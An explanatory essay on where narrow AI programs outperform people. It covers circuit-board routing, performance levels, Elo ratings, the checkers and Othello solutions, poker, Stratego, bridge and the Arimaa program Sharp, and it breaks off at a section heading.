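# Where narrow AI exceeds human performance and where people still lead

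## What it means for a program to be better than people

Computer programs outplay the best people at several board games. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. A year earlier, a program called Sharp beat three strong human players at Arimaa, a game whose inventor wanted it to be hard for computers. People still lead in laying out large circuit boards. Routing a board means drawing the copper lines that join the contacts of its electronic components while keeping the lines of different signals apart. Programs called autorouters, which do this automatically, have existed for decades, but *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rarely finish a complex production board, and that finishing one reliably still takes a human engineer working connection by connection in a design tool. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues,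 2026) reports that its best AI agent completed four of ten large boards without an error, while nine of the ten original layouts passed the same check.

### Narrow AI and generality

Go programs and autorouters are narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines the term almost the same way and adds that such a system excels in its own domain but cannot transfer what it has learned to another. Generality is the range of tasks that one system can do without being rebuilt or retrained for each. A large language model (LLM) is a general model trained mainly on text, and it may also use tools and images. It is far more general than a Go program, since the same LLM can summarise a contract, write code and discuss a Go position, though not necessarily well.

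Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, put performance and generality on separate axes. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. A chess engine is at the top of the performance axis and close to zero on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for dividing generality into only two categories, narrow and general. Their alternative, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside the original, has five degrees based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are.

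The criticism seems right, and the circuit-board agent illustrates it. The agent is narrow in that it only routes boards, but the part that revises the plan after a failed connection is Claude, a general LLM from Anthropic. Whether or not the agent counts as narrow, being very good at one task does not make a system broadly capable. AlphaGo does not qualify as superintelligence under the definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), because it is superhuman in only one domain.

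### Search and learning

Most strong programs for board games rely on game-tree search. From the current position, the program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, building a tree of possible continuations. It then works backwards from the ends of the branches, assuming each side picks its best move, to choose its current move.

Chess and Go have too many possible lines of play for a program to search them all. The average number of legal moves on a turn, called the branching factor, is about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go. Looking four turns ahead therefore produces about 1.5 million lines of play in chess (35 × 35 × 35 × 35) and about 3.9 billion in Go. Programs skip branches that cannot affect the choice, but they still cannot follow all the others to the end of the game. They stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, a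 rule or network that estimates who is winning from the position alone. People who played against older search programs learned to exploit this cut-off by building up slow advantages that would show only beyond the depth of the search.

An evaluation function can come from human experts, who write down what makes a position good, or from training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It tries an action and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score can measure something other than winning. Song and colleagues, for example, reward their routing agents for fewer rule violations, less copper and fewer jumps between the layers of the circuit board. In self-play, a program learns from games against versions of itself, which gives it an endless supply of opponents close to its own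 strength. Self-play suits games because the rules are exact and nobody has to judge who won.

Unlike narrow programs, LLMs are trained mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, usually followed by reinforcement learning. They can do a wide range of tasks because the first stage isn't specific to one like routing circuit boards or playing Go.

### Five levels of performance

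A common scale sorts the results of such systems into five levels:

- **Optimal:** no better performance is possible. Programs reached this level long ago at tic-tac-toe, and in 2007 at checkers.
- **Superhuman:** better than every human. Chess and Go programs are the usual examples.
- **High-human:** better than most humans. In a 2017 comparison with four radiologists, CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia in X-ray images, did better than three of them.
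- **Par-human:** similar to most humans. On the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports that Google's GeminiPro was statistically indistinguishable from people.
- **Sub-human:** worse than most humans. Large circuit boards belong here, provided that "humans" means the engineers who do this work.

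A program can reach one of the top two levels, optimal, without reaching the other, superhuman. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal but not superhuman, since any careful adult can also play the game perfectly and force a draw.

### The conditions behind the word "better"

The proviso about engineers matters because most adults cannot route a circuit board at all. An autorouter that is sub-human compared with engineers is therefore high-human compared with the general population. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, and much of the vagueness arises because the term does not specify the conditions chosen for the comparison, such as which people are included.

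Even researchers at one company, Google DeepMind, compare AI with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues measure a system against adults who already have the relevant skill, such as adults literate and fluent in English for English writing. In the later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program in the middle of the first group could rank near the top of the second. Neither sample is likely to include the best person in the world at a given task. Burnell and colleagues concede that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their cognitive faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the whole range of human ability. Showing that a program is superhuman in the strict sense therefore requires testing it against champions,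 which is easiest where a world ranking exists.

Tests against champions alone make it hard to date when a program passed the average player. In poker, for example, the forum survey *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that developers had tested programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. The creativity test, by contrast, compared the model with typical people. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had a higher mean score than the human participants, but this doesn't show that it is more creative than the most inventive people.

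Averages also hide failures. On that same test, GPT-4-turbo, a later version, used the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its answers, a pattern nobody would notice from a single list. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. Such an engine can win nearly every ordinary game and still be unreliable in a position an opponent has chosen to exploit its errors. Whether it counts as better than people depends on whether the comparison uses its average or its worst performance.

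Whether a program is better than people also depends on time and money. Burnell and colleagues leave response speed out of their list of faculties but want testers to measure it throughout, noting that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which paid crowd workers averaged about 64%. But o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, when a person could solve one for about $5. Prices for a given score have dropped steeply since, so a comparison that depends on cost should include its date.

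Access to tools can tilt a comparison in either direction. Burnell and colleagues want people and programs to have the same instructions, response format and external tools. They also recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including the software built around the model, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. Motivation also affects the comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about natural-language understanding, recommends that testers train human participants properly and pay them more, since developers put great effort into preparing the machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reporting the number of human participants and any differences between their test and the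 model's. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether a program beat experts at their best or a few tired volunteers.

The result of a comparison also depends on who set its rules. When OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat a top professional team, both sides could choose only from a restricted set of the game's characters, so people who play the full game had reason to discount the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim usually picks the set. The measured result can still be true, but it is risky to have one party both write the test and certify the outcome. Selection can favour people too. For their collection of real circuit boards, Song and colleagues kept only those whose existing layout was complete and free of rule violations, so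 the human side starts with nearly full marks.

### Elo ratings and a verdict that reverses

In two-player games the Elo rating turns much of this into arithmetic. It is a strength scale on which a difference in points predicts the expected score between two players, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score E is

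E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give D = 0 and E = 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had overtaken the best human by the standard of the day. One estimate puts its rating at about 2850, while Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. For Deep Blue against Carlsen at that rating, D = 2850 − 2882 = −32, which gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(32/400)), or about 0.45. Over a hundred games, Deep Blue should score about 45 points and lose narrowly. Whether it counts as superhuman or high-human therefore depends on which champion it is compared with.

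Both numbers are uncertain, and a gap of 32 points is small. Elo ratings are valid only within the pool of players whose games produced them, and Deep Blue played few games against people. Ratings of around 3700 for today's best engines are uncertain for the same reason, but the gap between them and people is too wide for this to matter. Under the Elo formula, a human player rated 2837 would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against such an engine.

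### Kinds of evidence

Few tasks outside games have an opponent to beat or a rating to compare, so other evidence is needed, and each kind has its own weakness. Many tests of image or text labelling, for example, treat the labels that people supplied as the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that such a test assumes people are superior, because a program loses a mark when it corrects a human mistake. The paper proposes a statistical method for estimating how accurate both sides are when all the available labels are imperfect. Exams have a different weakness. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that a bar exam is informative about people because those who do well on it tend to have other abilities that lawyers need, and nobody has shown that the same link holds for a program.

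| Kind of evidence | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Solved games such as checkers | Could any opponent, human or machine, do better? |
| Matches | Go, Arimaa | Does the program beat these players under these rules? |
| Deliberate attacks | Searches for positions that a program misjudges | How badly does it fail when someone looks for a weakness? |
| Fixed tests | Image labelling, examinations | Does it outscore this group of people on these items? |
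| Checked design work | Routed circuit boards | Does the finished design meet every rule that the checker covers? |
| Physical trials | Robot racing, table tennis | Does the skill survive real motion, sensors and delays? |
| Clinical or operational records | Medical screening, driving | Are outcomes better where the system is in use? |

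## Solved games and poker

The strongest evidence that a program plays well is a proof that no opponent, human or machine, can beat it, because a match only shows how the program did against the opponents it faced. Such proofs exist for some games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position.

### Weak and strong solutions

Solving a game means working out its result when neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but not a way to reach it. For example, the first player can always win Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, but nobody knows the winning moves on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise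 in legal play. Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, has a strong solution.

A weak solution to a drawn game guarantees that the program will not lose, but it may not include the moves that punish an opponent's mistake. Even a strong solution treats all draws as equal. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris (2014)* notes that many theoretical draws leave one player a single mistake away from losing. It calls a solution "ultra-strong" if it also improves the chances of beating a fallible opponent. An unbeatable program could therefore finish a tournament behind a riskier one that wins more games against weak players.

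### The checkers proof

Matches had not settled who was the best checkers player. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat the program Chinook in 1992, then withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built Chinook, wanted a proof that would settle the question for any opponent.

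Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to store, so the team worked from both ends of the game. The backward search started with every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on. The program could work out each result because play eventually either leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result was already known, or repeats, which is a draw. By 2005 the resulting endgame database covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

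The forward search started from the opening and followed lines of play until they reached the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and many lines reach the database early. If each position allows b moves, a full search d turns deep covers roughly b^d positions, but skipping irrelevant branches reduces that to about b^(d/2) at best.

White has seven replies to one of Black's opening moves. The team proved that one reply leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw, so the opening is a draw with perfect play. For Black's six other opening moves, the team only had to show that none of them wins for Black.

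Schaeffer and colleagues needed to solve 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings used in tournament checkers. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of all possible positions, and proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The computation had begun in 1989, with a break from 1996 to 2001, so hardware faults and programming errors were a concern. The team checked its results for consistency, and other people independently verified some components. A comparison of the main lines with published human analysis found errors only in the human analysis.

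### The claim that Othello is solved

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution for a much larger game, with around 10²⁸ positions. In Othello, players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8 × 8 board. Hiroki Takizawa, of the Japanese company Preferred Networks, listed about three million positions with 50 empty squares and estimated their values with Edax, a strong Othello program. He then picked 2,587 whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw with perfect play. To check these estimates, he used Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Every estimate was correct, which confirmed the draw.

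Takizawa concedes that this only just meets the standard for a weak solution. His unbeatable player looks up its moves in a table until 36 empty squares remain, then uses Edax to calculate the rest, which can take a lot of computation when the position is close. The player also may not take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

Othello is very likely a draw, but until somebody repeats the computation, that result has weaker support than the one for checkers. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (March 2024), a Japanese explainer, cautioned that nobody had yet refereed the paper or repeated the work. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read Takizawa's changes to the program and approved them in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023). His approval removes one worry about the search code, but it isn't a second run of the computation. The programs and results are public, so others can attempt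 one.

A strong solution looks far off. In a follow-up paper, *Semi-Strongly solved*, Takizawa (2024) tried to list every reachable position on a smaller 6 × 6 board but ran out of storage after four trillion. He settled for a solution covering every position that can arise when at least one side plays perfectly, which is enough for a program that always plays perfectly to exploit its human opponents' mistakes.

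### Hidden cards and exploitability

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but predictable betting gives away information about them. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents will soon learn to fold whenever that player bets. Good play therefore involves choosing some actions at random, with carefully set probabilities.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent, provided the players alternate seats. Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy is from this ideal, as the average amount a perfect opponent could win against it.

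In rock-paper-scissors for one dollar a game, choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 25 cents a game. Choosing equally is safe, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the pattern would win every game.

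### Learning from regret

The main method for finding such strategies in poker is counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times. At each decision, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much better or worse that action would have done than the program's current mixture of actions. It adds up these regrets over time and then favours actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

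Suppose a player with a particular hand faces a bet and currently folds, calls or raises with equal probability. The expected results, in chips, are invented for the example:

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected result | −3 | +2 | +4 |
| Regret | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Next probability | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The current mixture earns (−3 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 1 chip on average, and subtracting 1 from each result gives regrets of −4, 1 and 3. The positive regrets add up to 4, so the player will next call a quarter of the time and raise three quarters of the time.

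The opponent is learning too. If it adapts to the frequent raising so that a raise now loses 2 chips, the new mixture earns ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1. The new regrets are −2, +3 and −1, which bring the totals to −6, +4 and +2, so the player will now call two thirds of the time and raise one third.

In the full method, the program also weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual." The probabilities of choosing each action may keep swinging, but their average over all rounds settles. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players' average regret per game is at most ε, neither could gain more than 2ε per game on average by abandoning the averaged strategy.

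### What "essentially solved" means in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Michael Bowling, Neil Burch and colleagues announced in *Science* in 2015 that they had essentially solved it. Their program, Cepheus, used a faster variant of regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero, and ran for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. A perfect opponent could beat the finished program by an average of no more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

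That number is not zero, so the team had to explain why it was small enough. They imagined a person playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds, so luck alone would leave an uncertainty of 5 / √61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind, in the lifetime average. To be 95% confident of a real advantage, the player would need to be ahead by about 1.64 times that, or 1.05 thousandths, which is slightly more than even perfect play would be expected to win.

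The evidence here is close to that for checkers. Bowling and colleagues computed the bound over the whole game, so it holds against every opponent, and they needed no match to establish it. Unlike the checkers proof, theirs allows a small error. The bound also covers only average results, since anyone can still lose a session to bad cards.

### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit poker allows bets of almost any size up to all of a player's chips, which makes the game far too large to solve the same way. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, first computed a strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bets together. During play, it recalculated its strategy for the rest of each hand in finer detail. Overnight, it added responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used to exploit gaps in the simplified game.

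In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice with the cards swapped, so that one professional held the cards Libratus held against another. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a margin well beyond what luck could explain. But nobody could calculate how much it would lose to a perfect opponent in the full game. The match was good evidence that Libratus was better than those four players, but it didn't rule out that another player could find a weakness in its strategy.

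With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will avoid losing on average. A game can have several equilibria, and if each player picks a strategy from a different one, the combination may not be an equilibrium. A player can also lose because of how two opponents interact. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, trained by self-play and searched a few moves ahead, with no proof that it would avoid losing.

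In 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days at tables with five professionals, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. Brown and Sandholm controlled for luck by estimating how much of each result came from the cards and subtracting it. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That margin is just under two standard errors, so the result is worth taking seriously but is much less secure than the Libratus result.

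### Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. A hold'em opponent has 1,326 possible two-card hands, while a Stratego opponent has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that plays Stratego without any search. In such games, ordinary self-play tends to cycle, as each side adapts to the other's latest strategy. DeepNash's training discourages this by penalising each player for straying from a reference strategy. Once play settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats.

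The paper illustrates the method with matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Starting from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, the first round settles at 89.6% for one player and 26.3% for the other, and later rounds approach 50%. In this small game, the method provably converges. In Stratego, Perolat and colleagues could only approximate the method, and no computer could calculate how exploitable the result was.

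Over two weeks in April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against strong players on Gravon, an online games site. Its rating of 1799 put it third for the year, behind two people rated 1868 and 1831. This is strong human-level play, and the DeepNash paper claims only expert level.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim for a program called Ataraxos. The program brought search back by adding a second neural network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. It generates likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates possible moves and chooses one based on the results.

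In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the series, reports that the program's strategy was fixed and that Niemeijer knew it. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 85%, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Even with only 20 games, a rough 95% range for the score is 73% to 97%.

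Ataraxos also played challengers at the 2025 world championship and won about 95% of its games. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives its record as 39 wins and two losses, while InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) gives 38 wins in 40 games. Together with the Niemeijer series, this makes a good case that Ataraxos is superhuman, but the case rests entirely on results against people, because its developers have no counterpart to the Cepheus bound.

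The cost of reaching this level has fallen sharply. Infobae reports that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while repeating DeepNash's training at current prices would cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million. A similar result followed in Generals.io, an online strategy game where players cannot see most of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second score is less decisive, because an agent only as strong as its opponent would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

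### Contract bridge

Bridge has hidden cards, like poker, but is played with a partner. Two pairs first hold an auction, in which players bid to win a number of tricks and use the same bids to describe their hands to their partners. The pair that wins the auction then tries to take the tricks it promised. The rules require each pair to explain the meaning of its bids to its opponents. This is a problem for programs trained by self-play, since they can develop a private code that nobody knows how to explain.

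The best-known machine victory at bridge did not test bidding or defence. In 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, faced eight world champions over 800 deals. Each champion played the hand for the side that had won the auction, against two computer defenders, and NooK played the same cards against the same defenders. This controlled well for luck, and NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets of ten deals.

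Research on bidding has mostly compared programs with other programs. Haruka Kita and colleagues reported in 2024 that their bidding system outperformed WBridge5, a former computer bridge champion, but this does not show how it would do against an expert human pair. In October 2026, Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* still listed bridge among the games that machines had not completely mastered, and gave the missing auction as the reason.

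People still have the better claim to lead at the complete game, but mainly because no program has shown that it can beat a top team with bidding included. Tournament bridge already has a suitable test, in which two teams play the same deals at two tables. Each team holds at one table the cards its opponents hold at the other, so neither side gets better cards overall. A long match of this kind, with the program's bids properly explained, would be much better evidence than NooK's victory or the lack of a later one.

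## Arimaa, a game designed to resist computers

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in their 1997 match, using custom hardware that could examine about 200 million positions a second. The result led Omar Syed, a computer engineer, to design a board game in which that kind of search would be much less useful. He wanted the game to be enjoyable for people, playable with an ordinary chess set, and simple enough for his four-year-old son Aamir. He published the rules in 2002 and called the game Arimaa, which is "Aamir" spelled backwards with an extra "a" in front.

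Each player has, from strongest to weakest, an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, and arranges them freely on the two nearest rows of an 8 × 8 board. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces. Each step moves a piece one square forwards, backwards or sideways, except that rabbits cannot go backwards. A piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. A piece next to a stronger enemy is frozen, meaning its owner cannot move it, unless a friendly piece is also next to it. Four of the squares are traps, and a piece on a trap is captured if it has no friendly piece next to it. Players usually win by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

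### The Arimaa Challenge

Syed offered a $10,000 prize, open until 2020, for the first program to beat strong human players in an official match. Under the original terms, published on the Arimaa website, the year's best program played eight games against one human defender, and the developer of a winning program had to describe it in a technical journal. After two years Syed replaced the single defender with three, partly to take the pressure off one volunteer. The later terms on the website required the program to play at least three games against each defender and to run on a general-purpose, off-the-shelf computer, which ruled out special-purpose machines like Deep Blue.

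People easily beat programs from 2004 to 2014, winning 82 games and losing 15. In four of those losses, the human had given up a piece at the start as a handicap. David Fotland's program Bomb won the first five computer championships but, as Fotland (2015) recalls, lost to the human side five times in a row.

Progress was uneven, with the programs winning three games in 2010, one in 2011, three in 2012 and one in 2013. All three wins in 2012 came against the world's fifth-ranked player, while the two top-ranked players won all six of their games against the same program. The mini-match against the fifth-ranked player, taken alone, would have suggested that computers had caught up.

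### Alpha-beta search and 17,281 moves

The strongest Arimaa programs of this period mainly used alpha-beta search, a method from computer chess. It skips branches that cannot affect the result, so it gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth.

Suppose a program finds that move A guarantees a score of at least +3, and then that the opponent's first reply to move B leads to −2. The opponent could choose that reply or a better one, so B is worth at most −2, and the program can reject it without examining the other replies. Alpha-beta search applies this reasoning throughout the game tree. Alpha is the best score the player to move has secured so far. Beta is the score at which the opponent would have avoided the position by playing differently earlier. Once a move scores beta or more, the program stops searching that position.

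The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had no +3 for comparison and would have needed to examine the other replies to B. If the best move always comes first, searching one turn for each side means examining about 2b positions instead of b², where b is the number of legal moves.

Arimaa makes the full search enormous. Because a turn can combine four steps in so many ways, the average number of legal moves is about 17,281, according to a 2006 count that the Chess Programming Wiki cites, compared with about 35 in chess. One turn for each side therefore gives

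17,281² ≈ 3 × 10⁸ positions.

In chess, 3 × 10⁸ positions cover log(3 × 10⁸) / log(35), or about five and a half single moves. A second turn for each side raises the Arimaa total to about 9 × 10¹⁶ positions, and a machine with Deep Blue's speed would take about 14 years to examine them all. With perfect move ordering, a program would need to examine only about 35,000 positions to cover one turn each. No program can order moves perfectly, since it would have to know the best move already, but even a fairly good guess greatly reduces the search.

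A large branching factor alone doesn't make a game hard for computers, because people have to deal with all those moves too. David Wu (2015), Sharp's developer, argues in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that people cope better in Arimaa because the board changes slowly. Pieces move one square at a time, so a plan or a judgement about one corner usually stays valid for several turns. Captures are also less frequent than in chess, and opposing elephants often tie each other down defending traps. A program therefore has few captures to count and must judge small positional differences, which its evaluation function may do badly.

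Arimaa's branching factor is about 70 times Go's, but Arimaa's best players lost to a program in 2015, before Go's best players did. That program was built much like a chess engine.

### How Sharp found the moves worth searching

Wu improved Sharp mainly by making it spend less time on bad moves and judge positions better. His earliest major improvement to the search, from his Harvard undergraduate thesis (Wu, 2011), used strong players' games to predict which moves an expert would consider.

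The method treats each position in an expert's game as a contest between all the legal moves, which the move the expert played has won. Every move has a set of features, such as capturing a horse or defending a trap, and every feature has a strength. Multiplying the strengths of a move's features gives the strength of the move, written γ. The predicted probability that an expert would choose move j is

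P(j) = γ(j) / (sum of γ over all legal moves).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capturing a horse has a strength of 6, defending a trap 2 and moving to the edge 0.5. A move that captures a horse and defends a trap then has a strength of 6 × 2 = 12. If the only alternatives are a move that just defends a trap and one that just goes to the edge, the strengths total 14.5, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 83%, 14% and 3%. Training adjusts the strengths to make the moves that experts played as probable as possible.

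Wu trained this model on several thousand games by players rated at least 2100 on the Arimaa website, then tested it on about 21,000 other positions. It ranked the expert's move first only 15% of the time, but placed it in the top 1% of moves 81% of the time and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. The model was a poor substitute for an expert but a very good filter, so Sharp used it to decide how deeply to search each move. Sharp searched moves outside the top 10% one step less deeply, and those outside the top 20% two steps less deeply.

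Ranking all the moves took about a tenth of a second, which was acceptable for the position on the board but far too slow for the many positions deeper in the search tree. For the 2015 version, Wu wrote code that directly generated promising moves, such as pushing an enemy piece near a trap or rescuing a threatened one. To find what the code was missing, he looked for positions where Sharp rated an expert's move well above every move the code had produced. He then added code to generate that type of move and repeated the process.

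The finished move generators produced only about 3% of legal moves. By Sharp's own evaluation, choosing only from those moves lost an average of about 6% of a rabbit's value per turn. Sharp could then search the other moves up to four steps less deeply. Adding the generators raised Sharp's strength by 80 Elo points in test games, more than any other single change to the search in several years.

A change to the search tree made this selectivity possible. Earlier versions of Sharp considered a turn one step at a time, with about 30 options per step, to avoid listing thousands of complete moves. But after trying one promising four-step move, the program had to work through the other moves that began with the same step before it could try one that began differently. From 2014, Sharp put single steps and longer sequences in the same list, so it could try several promising complete moves in quick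 succession.

### Evaluation written by hand

Sharp's evaluation function was thousands of lines of code that Wu wrote and adjusted by hand. It counted material and estimated who controlled each trap, how freely the elephants could move and which pieces were in danger. The most valuable addition for 2015 was a better measure of whether pieces stood near the enemy pieces they could most efficiently dominate, such as a camel near a horse. Human players had long known that this mattered. The change gained nearly 80 Elo points, and penalising strong pieces for crowding into one area gained about 35 more.

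Another addition dealt with a trick that people used against programs. A player who was losing would sacrifice several pieces to start a rabbit attack in one corner. The program would take the pieces, although the attack could end the game before its extra material mattered. Wu changed the evaluation to estimate Gold's chance of winning as

g + p × (1 − g − s),

where g and s are the chances that Gold's or Silver's attack soon decides the game, and p is Gold's chance if the game goes on longer.

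Suppose Gold can take a sacrificed piece, which would raise p to 0.95 but give Silver's attack a 30% chance of success. With g at zero, Gold's overall chance would be 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. If declining leaves p at 0.85 and s at 5%, Gold's chance is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, so Gold should decline. A program that used only p would take the piece. The change added about 15 Elo points in tests against older versions, which were unlikely to set such traps as deliberately as a person would.

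Wu wrote Sharp's evaluation himself, and the part of the program that learned did so from human games. He had Sharp play hundreds or thousands of games against its older versions to check whether his changes had worked, but the program did not learn from those games.

### What the 7–2 result shows

In the 2015 Challenge, Sharp beat Mathew Brown 2–1, Jean Daligault 2–1 and Lev Ruchka 3–0. The defenders' world rankings were first, fourth and thirteenth, and according to the Arimaa website, Brown won that year's human world championship and Daligault came third.

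Nine games are still very few. If Sharp had been exactly as good as its opponents, each game would have been like a coin toss, since tournament Arimaa has no draws. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. Of these, 36 contain seven wins, nine contain eight and one contains nine, so the chance of at least seven wins is

(36 + 9 + 1) / 512 ≈ 9%.

The Elo formula, turned around, gives the rating lead that the score implies:

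D = 400 × log₁₀(7 / 2) ≈ 218 points.

That estimate is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for Sharp's underlying winning rate runs from about 40% to 97%, so Sharp could have been anywhere from 70 Elo points weaker than the defenders to more than 600 points stronger. Deep Blue's victory was no more conclusive by this measure, since it won two games, lost one and drew three.

The same calculation for Sharp's other results against people shows how much the choice of games matters:

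| Games | Sharp's score | Chance of doing at least this well if equal | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Challenge games | 7–2 | 9% | 218 |
| Brown and Daligault only | 4–2 | 34% | 120 |
| Screening before the Challenge | 28–2 | less than 1 in 2 million | 458 |

The 4–2 score in the second row is the most relevant to whether Sharp was superhuman, but it is weak evidence because an equal player would score that well or better about a third of the time. The screening result is much too one-sided to be luck, but the screening players could have been, on average, much weaker than Brown.

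All nine of Sharp's games give a fairer measure of its strength than the first six alone. Sharp won those six, which secured the prize. A player evenly matched with its opponents would do that only once in 64 attempts. But Sharp lost two of the next three games, and choosing the best run after seeing the results makes any record look more impressive.

The format of the Challenge also left room for luck. A program had to win at least two of three games against each defender to take the prize. A program as strong as the defenders would do this one time in eight, and would have about a 49% chance of doing it at least once in five annual attempts. The programs before 2015 were too weak for repeated attempts to explain much of the eventual win, but a prize that stays open until somebody wins it is more likely to be won through luck than one decided by a single planned match.

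### Evidence from ratings and earlier years

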